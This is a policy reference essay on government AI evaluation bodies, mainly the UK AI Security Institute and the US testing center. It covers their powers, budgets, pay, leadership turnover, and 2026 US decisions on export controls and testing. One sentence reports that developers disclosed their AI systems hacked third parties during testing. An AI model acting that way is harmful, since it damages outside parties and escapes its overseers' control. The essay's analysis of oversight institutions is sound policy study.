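# Central AI evaluation bodies: how they are designed and what powers they need over staff and budgets

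## What is a central AI evaluation body, and what powers can it hold?

A central AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) and brings together the companies that build them and the government agencies that understand the dangers. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in 2023, both called the AI Safety Institute. Japan and the European Union followed in 2024, and late that year the British institute (UK AISI) counted ten institutes in an international network. UK AISI has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Its American counterpart, a unit of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The latest name follows an executive order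 directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

These bodies mainly do pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. A minister told Parliament that UK AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers in both countries take part voluntarily.

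How much a central AI evaluation body can achieve may depend on who appoints its head, who sets its salaries and who controls its budget, and on whether it has any power over the agencies whose help it needs. This idea is plausible but disputed.

### Why governments test centrally

When a model gives a detailed answer to a question about making a nerve agent, judging the danger requires knowing whether the answer is right and whether it supplies a step that an attacker could not easily find elsewhere. That knowledge is classified for nuclear weapons and for parts of biology, chemistry and cyber attack, and the people who have it work for defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Most of a developer's staff lack the clearance to see it, so they cannot assess the model's answer, and they also have a stake in the result.

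The agencies have a different problem, which is that they do not have the model. They could wait for the release and test the public version, but it refuses many dangerous requests, so the tests would reveal little about what the model could do once somebody had broken its safeguards. Testers want a version without the refusals, which only the developer can supply, and NIST reports that developers frequently do. Getting a model's best performance also takes engineering skills that a specialist in pathogens has no particular reason to have, such as writing software around the model and giving it tools and repeated attempts.

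A central body combines the two halves and saves developers from negotiating with each agency separately. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the US center industry's "primary point of contact" in government for this purpose. Capacity is also a concern. Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind the systems themselves. Jake Taylor, who founded the US center and now runs an AI company, wrote this after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their systems hacked third parties during testing.

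### One evaluation, step by step

Take an American developer in the second half of 2026, with a new model some weeks from release.

The government first needs access to the models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US center works under memoranda of understanding with individual companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have updated versions of their 2024 terms. President Trump opened a further route, for cyber risks only, with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer can refuse, and the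 order expressly creates no licence or permit. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that if a major developer declines, nobody tests its model. British access also began voluntarily, with promises that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, according to Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*.

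The center can write its own tests or work with outsiders, as it did on DualChem, a set of chemistry tests that the company Scale released in October 2026 (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then measure memory, so governments hold some questions back. NIST opened a testbed in July 2026 that runs models on sequestered data, and UK AISI keeps its methods confidential because of the risk of manipulation (*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*).

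For the cyber tests under the order, however, other agencies make the choice. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the signals-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold. NIST's director has a consulting role. The White House settled the wider framework in August but had not released the text as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Mingyan Liu objects, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. At this stage, the NSA can turn down a cyber test that the center thinks is important. The developer can also withhold the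 version of its model without safeguards, in which case some tests lose most of their value.

For classified expertise, the US center convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies who advise on national-security testing. Evaluators from across government "may participate" in a given evaluation, but neither NIST's account of the arrangement nor the executive order describes a way for the center to require it. An agency with only a few weapons scientists can decline because they are busy or because the information is too sensitive to share.

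Testers usually take their results to the developer, who can repair the safeguards before release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* presents this as a main use of the British tests. However, American officials share their cyber assessments only "as appropriate" under the order, and may withhold a finding that would reveal the classified benchmark. A developer that receives a finding may also decide not to change anything.

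The body also advises ministers, or in Washington the Commerce Secretary and the White House. UK AISI intends its evaluations as early warnings and does not certify any system as safe, as the industry association techUK (2024) explains. Ministers can disregard the body's advice, and the officials between them and the body can fail to pass it on. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable in 2026, CAISI had apparently run tests only days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision. This conclusion deserves some caution because the discussions were closed and Transformer was not part of them.

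Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. The developer can object that a report would expose trade secrets, a security agency can classify the findings, and the government of the day can forbid publication. UK AISI publishes selected results within these limits. In the United States, the administration reportedly ordered the center to stop publishing its model reports (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

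### Coordinator, operating agency, regulator

People often use the terms "operating agency," "coordinator" and "regulator" loosely, though much of the argument about AI testing depends on the differences between them. An operating agency does the work itself, with its own staff and money. A coordinator tries to align the work of agencies it does not command; it can call meetings, draft plans and complain to a superior. A regulator can compel people or organizations outside itself to act, under a law with consequences for disobedience.

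One organisation can fill more than one of these roles. The US center is an operating agency because it runs evaluations, and it also coordinates through the taskforce, but it does not regulate. CISA runs its own services and can also issue binding directives on the cyber defences of civilian federal agencies, which gives it something close to a regulator's power inside the government. The European Union's AI Office is backed by a binding statute. The US Commerce Department can block a model through export controls, but the center, which is several levels down in the same department, cannot.

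Each role can fail differently. An operating agency without enough skilled people runs shallow tests or none. A coordinator without leverage ends up with tests run in four places using four methods, and without the best weapons scientist. An evaluator without a regulator's authority can have excellent staff and willing partners but no model to test, because the developer refused to provide it. More money for salaries would help an agency improve shallow tests, but it wouldn't get an evaluator access to a model that the developer has withheld.

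### A grid of powers

A central AI evaluation body can hold internal powers over its own appointments, pay and budget, and external powers over the appointments, staff or budgets of other agencies. The table lists the six powers that matter most for testing.

| Power | Kind | What the body can do with it | Who decides otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the head | Internal | Choose a director for technical skill, and keep that person when ministers change | The president, a minister or the parent agency |
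| Hire staff | Internal | Pick a specialist and make an offer without the ordinary civil-service competition | The personnel office, under general rules |
| Set pay | Internal | Offer a salary nearer to a developer's | The government-wide pay scale |
| Hold a budget line | Internal | Plan a year of tests and buy computing time for them | The parent agency, which divides up its own total |
| Review or move other agencies' money | External | Declare a partner's request for AI testing inadequate, or shift funds towards it | Each agency, with the central budget office and the legislature |
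| Assign other agencies' staff | External | Require a partner to lend a weapons specialist for a given test | The agency that employs the specialist |

A body may hold only part of each power. A director may choose her staff but need approval for each salary, and a coordinator may comment on another agency's budget but not change it. A president can also assign new work without changing existing powers. Executive Order 14409 gives several agencies new duties in AI testing, but its closing provisions preserve the legal authority of every agency and the budget functions of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that assembles the president's spending requests. Such clauses are routine in American executive orders. The order also provides no new money, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and leaves open who should do which part of the technical work.

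The grid leaves out access to models and the right to publish because both are independent of the six powers. Access comes from a developer's consent or from a law. By May 2026 the US center had agreements with all five major American developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but no statute gave it permanent standing. Publication also depends on people outside the body. The center's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service.

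### The claim that these powers decide influence

The case for giving a central evaluation body such powers is a chain of premises, and each could be wrong.

The case for a central body begins with the premise that evaluation needs scarce experts, which is probably true. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, lists AI research engineers, cyber and biosecurity experts, structural biologists, and researchers who know how to validate a measurement. Developers want many of the same people. A government can buy some of the skill from outside, as the work with Scale shows, but it then needs someone of its own who can tell a good test from a bad one.

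The next step in the argument is that those experts will come only for competitive pay and a quick offer. Slow hiring is a real problem. Defense One (2026) reports that the US Tech Force, a federal scheme that began recruiting cyber talent in December 2025, had hired just 10 people by late May. That figure doesn't show whether the cause was pay, paperwork or a lack of applicants. Some people also accept a large loss to do this work. Collin Burns gave up equity in Anthropic and moved across the country to become the center's director, though the administration removed him after four days. An evaluation body can also get expertise through guest researchers and partnerships with non-profits. Neither pay nor speed helps if there are no vacancies, and at the end of September 2026 NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* showed none in any of the teams it listed.

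The argument depends most on the next premise, that agencies follow whoever controls their money and their careers, but this premise has the least direct support from AI testing. A laboratory manager in a defence agency gets her budget through that agency and her promotion from its senior staff. If the central body asks for two of her scientists for a month, she loses their work, and the people who judge hers may see no benefit. A coordinator who could reduce her funding, or reward the scientists she lent, would give her more reason to agree. But officials also respond to law, professional pride and calls from the president's office, and how much each matters is an empirical question. Older coordinators, such as those in drug policy and intelligence, provide a longer record of evidence on it.

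It follows that a coordinator without these powers will be ignored. To make this claim testable, "ignored" can reasonably be taken to mean that agencies decline to lend staff or share knowledge when doing so would disadvantage them, and that decisions about models are the same as they would have been without the tests. A coordinator that lacked these powers but regularly changed decisions would count against the claim, as would one that had them and was still ignored.

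The chain supports two separate recommendations. It supports internal powers through the premises about experts and pay, and external powers only through the premise about money and careers. Someone could therefore accept that a testing body must be able to hire well and still think it needs no say over the NSA's budget.

### The rival claim

The opposing view is that political backing and technical reputation can replace formal powers over staff and budgets. If a prime minister or president clearly wants the tests done, agencies will lend their staff without anyone having to control their budgets. If the testers keep finding flaws that others missed, developers and agencies will seek them out.

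The main example is UK AISI. Like the US center, it has no regulatory powers, but Transformer judges it more influential across government and notes that its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. The same article reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with none. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also attributes the country's role to close working relationships with developers, but this is weak evidence, because the government is praising its own institute. A larger problem is that UK AISI has almost six times the US center's funding and more than three times its staff, by Transformer's figures, so its reputation may be a result of its funding.

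So the two claims partly overlap, because a body needs skilled people to earn a reputation for finding flaws, and hiring them may require the internal powers that are necessary under the central claim. The sharper disagreement is over external powers, and whether agencies cooperate because a respected body with a powerful ally asks them to, or only because somebody can penalize them for refusing.

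Backing from the top also carries risks. When officials asked the US center's staff to report informally to a White House office in autumn 2026, some observers expected more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that the administration would alter or mute the findings, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A patron can also lose interest or leave office, whereas a power set in statute is harder to take away. The years after a patron leaves therefore give the best evidence for deciding between the two claims. Neither claim quite covers a third possibility, which is a legal duty to listen to the center. Transformer's diagnosis of the US center is that nobody in the government or at the developers has such a duty, and a legislature could create one without giving the center control over any salary or budget.

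## What happened to the US testing center in 2025 and 2026?

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order that told NIST to write guidelines for AI testing. Congress passed no law establishing the institute, so it began with only the powers that NIST and the department gave it. A later administration could rename or reorganize it without a vote in Congress.

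Much of what the center works with today dates from its first fourteen months. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. That November it began chairing the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, whose first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. By the end of the year it had also published reports with the British institute on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

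President Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute survived. Lutnick renamed it CAISI that June. Transformer, citing two unnamed people familiar with the center, reports that testing and research continued as they had under Biden.

The renaming in autumn 2026 was just as easy. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order behind it, Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, covers only non-statutory documents and changes no statute. If Congress had fixed the center's name in law, the administration would have needed Congress to change it.

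The testing agreements are no more secure. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, and that same month the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation, so it is unclear whether the terms had changed. More money or faster hiring would not have helped, because the center did not control its own public record.

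### A taskforce that the president went around

The center chaired the TRAINS taskforce but had no control over its member agencies' staff or budgets. This mattered in June 2026, when Trump wanted the government to test the cyber abilities of new models. TRAINS was already an interagency testing group chaired by a technical office, but Executive Order 14409 mentions neither the taskforce nor the center. It gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a new process.

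Those agencies are to consult NIST's director only while they design the benchmark and the voluntary framework. When the NSA's director then decides whether a particular model is a "covered frontier model", the order says he should consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Defense Department, but it does not list Commerce.

This looks like the weakness that the central claim predicts, since the coordinator had no external powers and someone else gave its members a similar job. But such powers might not have helped. A president can give the NSA a task no matter who reviews its budget, and the cyber tests were classified, which was a reason to choose the NSA anyway. The order doesn't cover biological, chemical or nuclear testing, so TRAINS may still be useful there, though it is unclear how active it still is. When Transformer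 described the center's duties in mid-2026, it said the center "theoretically" coordinates federal agencies on AI risks.

### Three heads between April and July

The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April 2026, four days after he started. The removal is well established, and the Associated Press story on ABC News also describes a director hired and fired within days. Transformer says that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher, but the motive is less certain because Transformer doesn't say who those people were.

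Whoever picked Burns lacked the power to keep him, and no law required the White House to give a reason. The episode also hurts recruitment in a way that is hard to measure, because the next researcher at a leading developer who considers the job will know what happened to Burns.

Chris Fall, who took over the same month, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He was advising the deputy secretary of commerce when he got the job. He resigned in July after about three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), which gives no reason. It cites an unnamed Commerce Department official who indicated that everybody had understood from the start that the appointment was interim.

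That remark is convenient for the department because it makes a resignation look like the planned end of a temporary job. If it is true, it is not much more reassuring, because the center would have had a temporary head during the months when the administration was deciding what to do about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. The companies and agencies dealing with him may also have known he was temporary.

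NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the center's acting head. He had reportedly been considering candidates for the permanent post for some weeks, and officials expected to name someone within weeks. On 8 November, nearly sixteen weeks after news of the resignation, ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent leader.

One advantage of Raman's double role is that the center's acting head also runs the agency that divides up the money. But he has all of NIST to manage, and the center has no director of its own to argue with him when its needs conflict with those of NIST's other laboratories. It isn't known why the search has taken so long. The administration may be unable to agree on a candidate, or good candidates may not want a job that two people left within four months. Letting the center appoint its own head might solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

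### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Export controls restrict which goods and technology may go to foreign buyers and users. The Commerce Department administers them through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which is separate from NIST. The decision to impose them on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable was therefore formally the department's, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people with access to the president. It names David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick, who heads the Commerce Department, apparently had less influence.

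Transformer also cites Politico's list of the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos: Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Jeffrey Kessler (who heads the export-control bureau) and three White House aides. The list includes nobody from the center or NIST. Fall did, though, hold technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, and he had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do.

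The argument then moved to whether Anthropic could reopen access. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company, while Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept pushing demands closer to Sacks's position. In this account, nobody cites the center's test results as the reason to impose or relax the controls.

Transformer concludes only that the center's tests "seem" to have had little influence. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also supports work on AI safety, and the article argues for a stronger center. A more basic problem is that the test results are secret, so outsiders can't compare them with the decision. The center may have found a serious danger and told Fall, whose superiors then acted on it and took the credit, or it may have found nothing that the officials didn't already believe. Politico's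 list of participants is better evidence than any inference about what the officials were thinking.

Less is public about GPT-5.6. The administration delayed OpenAI's release and then approved it. Transformer reports that the center was only peripherally involved, but doesn't name the officials who decided. The June order creates no licence, so the delay presumably came from pressure, or from the knowledge that the government had just used export controls against a competitor. An evaluator has little chance of influencing a process like that, because nobody is required to ask for its findings at any stage.

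None of the six powers in the grid would clearly have changed these decisions. Higher salaries might have helped the center run a better test, but the same people would have met afterwards to decide. A say over the NSA's budget would not have given Fall more influence with the president than Bessent or Wiles had. A director with a secure post and a reputation of his own might have had a better chance of being included in the meetings, which is an indirect argument for the power to appoint. The legal duty to listen, discussed earlier, fits the problem more closely. Even a modest version, requiring officials to receive the center's findings and answer them in writing before restricting or clearing a model, would have made the tests part of the process.

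### The halt to publication

In June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. ABC News reports that the center "suddenly stopped" making the assessments public, but does not say who gave the order. Neither outlet names an official or cites a written instruction. Both agree that publication stopped, but there is little public evidence about who made the decision or why.

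Congress began asking about it in August. By then OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company may have mixed motives, because a developer can benefit when a credible government tester finds its products safe or keeps its findings private. In November the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

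The DualChem chemistry tests still came out in October, and NIST issued guidance on AI incidents jointly with the NSA and CISA. But the center no longer publishes its judgements of particular models. Outsiders need these most, because they would show whether the government had acted on a warning or ignored one.

The center has no right to publish its findings, and a bigger budget would not have given it one either. Congress may still be able to obtain them. Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections, according to Whisnant's *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (2026), so from January 2027 Democrats will run the committees that can call witnesses and demand documents. They could obtain a report that the center is not free to release, although the administration can resist, and classified findings would probably not become public.

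### Two White House managers

On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The three, whose names are not public, would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Cairncross. The same report says that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. That would be about April, the month the White House removed Burns.

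These claims come from anonymous sources who have reasons to tell the story differently. A White House official described the plan and blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the White House in, which makes the arrangement sound like his idea rather than a loss of authority. Reuters could not immediately reach either institution for comment.

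The Associated Press account from November, which ABC News carried, partly confirms this. Two former government officials said that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They too spoke anonymously, to protect current staff from repercussions. The story does not say which office it was, how many people were involved or whether anybody had moved. It is reasonably likely that the White House has taken closer control of the center, since two news organisations heard this from different kinds of sources. The number three and the date of the invitation are less certain.

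The effect on the center depends on how the move works. If the three officials are seconded, they stay on the Commerce Department's payroll, so a small organisation loses senior people without gaining vacancies or freeing their salaries to hire replacements. If they stay at the center and only their reporting line changes, the center keeps their labour but has two sets of superiors: Raman and the department, and Kratsios and Cairncross. The word "informally" suggests the second arrangement, and also means there may be no document setting out whose instructions take priority when they conflict.

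Losing control over its own staff would normally weaken the center, but its new managers could bring its findings to the NSA's director, who decides whether a model is covered. The June order left the Commerce Department out of that decision. However, the director should first consult a group of officials that includes Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross. No public evidence shows that the center's findings have reached the director this way. That would depend on two individuals and their willingness to pass on results that the president might not like.

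### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, on his social network on 4 October 2026. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force will coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. It will also handle contact with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Its chair, Jay Clayton, had become director of national intelligence in August. KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* notes that he had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial-markets regulator, and served as the federal prosecutor for southern New York.

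The table lists the participants named in press reports and may be incomplete. Most come from the reported charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Bessent.

| Participant | Main post | Part in the Force | What the post already offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chair | A say over the intelligence agencies' budgets |
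| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman, Federal Trade Commission | Vice chair | Investigations of companies |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Vice chair | The Pentagon's research programmes |
| Scott Kupor | Director, Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair | Government-wide hiring rules |
| JD Vance | Vice president | Member | Access to the president |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Member | A joint lead on the classified cyber benchmark |
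| Pete Hegseth | Defense secretary | Member | The department that contains the NSA |
| David Sacks | Co-chair, President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Outside participant | The council's advice to the president |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state | Outside participant | No current government powers |

None of these people works at the Commerce Department, which houses the government's own frontier-model testers. Many of them are defence and intelligence officials, which fits a Washington Post report, relayed in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, that the intelligence agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects in the Associated Press story, also carried by La Nación in Argentina, that treating model safety as a national-security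 matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An intelligence chief does have less reason than a standards agency to publish what he learns.

The Force has few visible powers as a body. Trump did not specify its authority or oversight duties in his post, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Press accounts of the charter describe members, subjects and a deadline but no budget or staff. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the panel will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", so for now it works within current law.

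The Force could still act through its members. Kupor can make it easier for agencies to hire AI specialists, and Hegseth can tell the NSA to cooperate. But each would be using the powers of his own office, and the Force has no apparent means of compelling a member who disagrees. Clayton's influence over intelligence budgets does not extend to the Commerce Department or the Treasury. He is a coordinator in the sense this reference uses, though he has unusually powerful colleagues and, at least at first, the president's attention.

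His access to that attention has already changed once. The Force was to report to Trump and to Wiles, who had also been among those pressing for Anthropic's models to come back. The White House (2026) announced on 6 November that Stephen Miller would succeed her as chief of staff, effective 9 November according to Whisnant. Nothing public indicates that Miller is hostile to the Force or to the center. But barely five weeks after its launch, the Force had lost the senior official through whom it was supposed to work, and no statute makes its position independent of her successor's interests.

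Clayton has 120 days to produce a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The deadline is about 1 February 2027 if the count starts with the announcement. According to the Hindustan Times, the charter proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Imposing that duty would require new legal authority, and Clayton has said that the group will also consider what Congress could do. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who helped draft a bill on the center, complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

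The Force held its first meeting in mid-October. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, reports that members adopted the charter and commissioned a study of risks. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. It was assigned to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. The White House confirmed to the Associated Press that the study had been commissioned, so this does not depend on anonymous sources or a partisan outlet.

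The coordinator sought technical evidence from the council, a panel of outside advisers to the president, even though the center already has staff who test models for cyber and biological dangers. The council may ask the center for its results, and it can take a broader view than a testing office. Even so, the center had an acting head and no apparent role in the process.

Other parts of the government have set up their own units. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, led by two officials who report to the attorney general. Its job is to stop foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters from manipulating American AI, and it is supposed to work with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A coordinator with control over budgets might have asked whether another task force was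 needed, though Clayton may have welcomed it, and investigating crime is properly the Justice Department's job.

Most of the Force's visible work so far concerns the companies. On 29 September, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and oversight by its board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order. In June the president wanted the government to examine models before release, but in September he endorsed "self-policing". Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with the center in May, did not sign the accord.

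Members of the Force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House statement summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance. The companies choose and pay the auditors, and the published terms give the center no part in checking the auditors' work. The December dates do not settle what role remains for government testing if the largest developers set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators, a question that Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, had already raised in the Associated Press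 story.

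## How is the UK's AI Security Institute staffed, funded and directed?

The UK gave its AI testing body funding and a chair who reported to the prime minister before it had tested any models. In 2023, then-Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalls in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the pace of development had surprised even them. His government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor from outside the civil service, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

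Ministers modelled the unit on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce and promised it the same "delegated authority", which generally means freedom to take decisions that would otherwise go up through a department. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 a valuation of $900 billion was possible, according to The New York Times, so the job cost him a great deal of money.

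The Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023) describes "a start-up inside government" that would do the evaluations a neutral third party should do. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, and by spring 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

The start-up then became part of an ordinary department. In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate is a division of a ministry with no separate legal existence, so ministers can move it without asking Parliament. Andy Burnham did so within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026. He broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A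 second government announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, places it specifically in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet.

The institute is back near the prime minister, where it began. It has a good deal of practical freedom over hiring and pay, and a named sum in the government's spending plans, but all of this depends on administrative decisions. It has no power over the staff or budget of any other agency.

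### The money

In June 2026, UK AISI put its funding at £66 million a financial year. Most of that presumably comes from the £240 million it was allocated in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last just over three and a half years. The New York Times gives a figure of £360 million, but this appears to be all the government money committed to the institute, not an annual budget.

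The Treasury added £120 million to the institute's budget in October 2026 but did not say how many years the money has to cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). It would raise the annual budget by 60% if spread over three years, and by less than 20% if spread over ten.

Some of the institute's resources don't appear in its budget. It has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, so it doesn't have to rent some of the machines its tests need.

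The institute also awards more than £15 million in grants. One scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for at least 25 projects. Grants pay for work by academics who would not join the civil service. They are less useful for testing an unreleased model, because a developer may not want to share it with 25 university groups.

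### Pay and recruitment

The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. The New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, so only the order of magnitude of the total is certain.

Their pay combines a base salary, similar to ordinary civil-service pay, with a technical allowance that brings the total closer to what a specialist could earn elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job notice from summer 2026, gives the full pay scale.

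| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the institute can pay its best researchers another £10,000 or more without raising it. The notice places the job outside the government's pay framework for other digital and data specialists.

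Employees lose some pension by receiving part of their pay as an allowance, because the employer's contribution of 28.97% applies only to base salary. At Level 7 the contribution is about £21,600, or 15% of total pay. An earlier notice, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist*, lists the same total pay for Levels 5 and 6 but lower base salaries and higher allowances. Base salaries at those levels later rose by nearly £6,000 and allowances fell by the same amount, so staff gained some pension but no extra total pay.

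These salaries are high for the British government but low for the industry. Many of the institute's researchers gave up multimillion-dollar packages, according to The New York Times, and some call the job a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. The institute seems to plan for this. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advertisement for one of its posts, lists a minimum commitment of 24 months and four days a week.

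If 100 technical staff all earned the top rate of £145,000, their salaries and pension contributions would cost about £16.7 million, a quarter of the £66 million budget. The rest has to cover senior leaders, policy and operations staff, grants, computing and everything else. The same technical payroll, about $22 million, would exceed the US center's entire funding for 2026.

UK AISI also hires differently from most of the civil service. British departments usually ask candidates to answer in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), which rewards people who have practised it, but UK AISI does not require it. Technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments such as a coding test, and then have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. The institute must still select on merit under the rules of the Civil Service Commission, which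 oversees fair recruitment.

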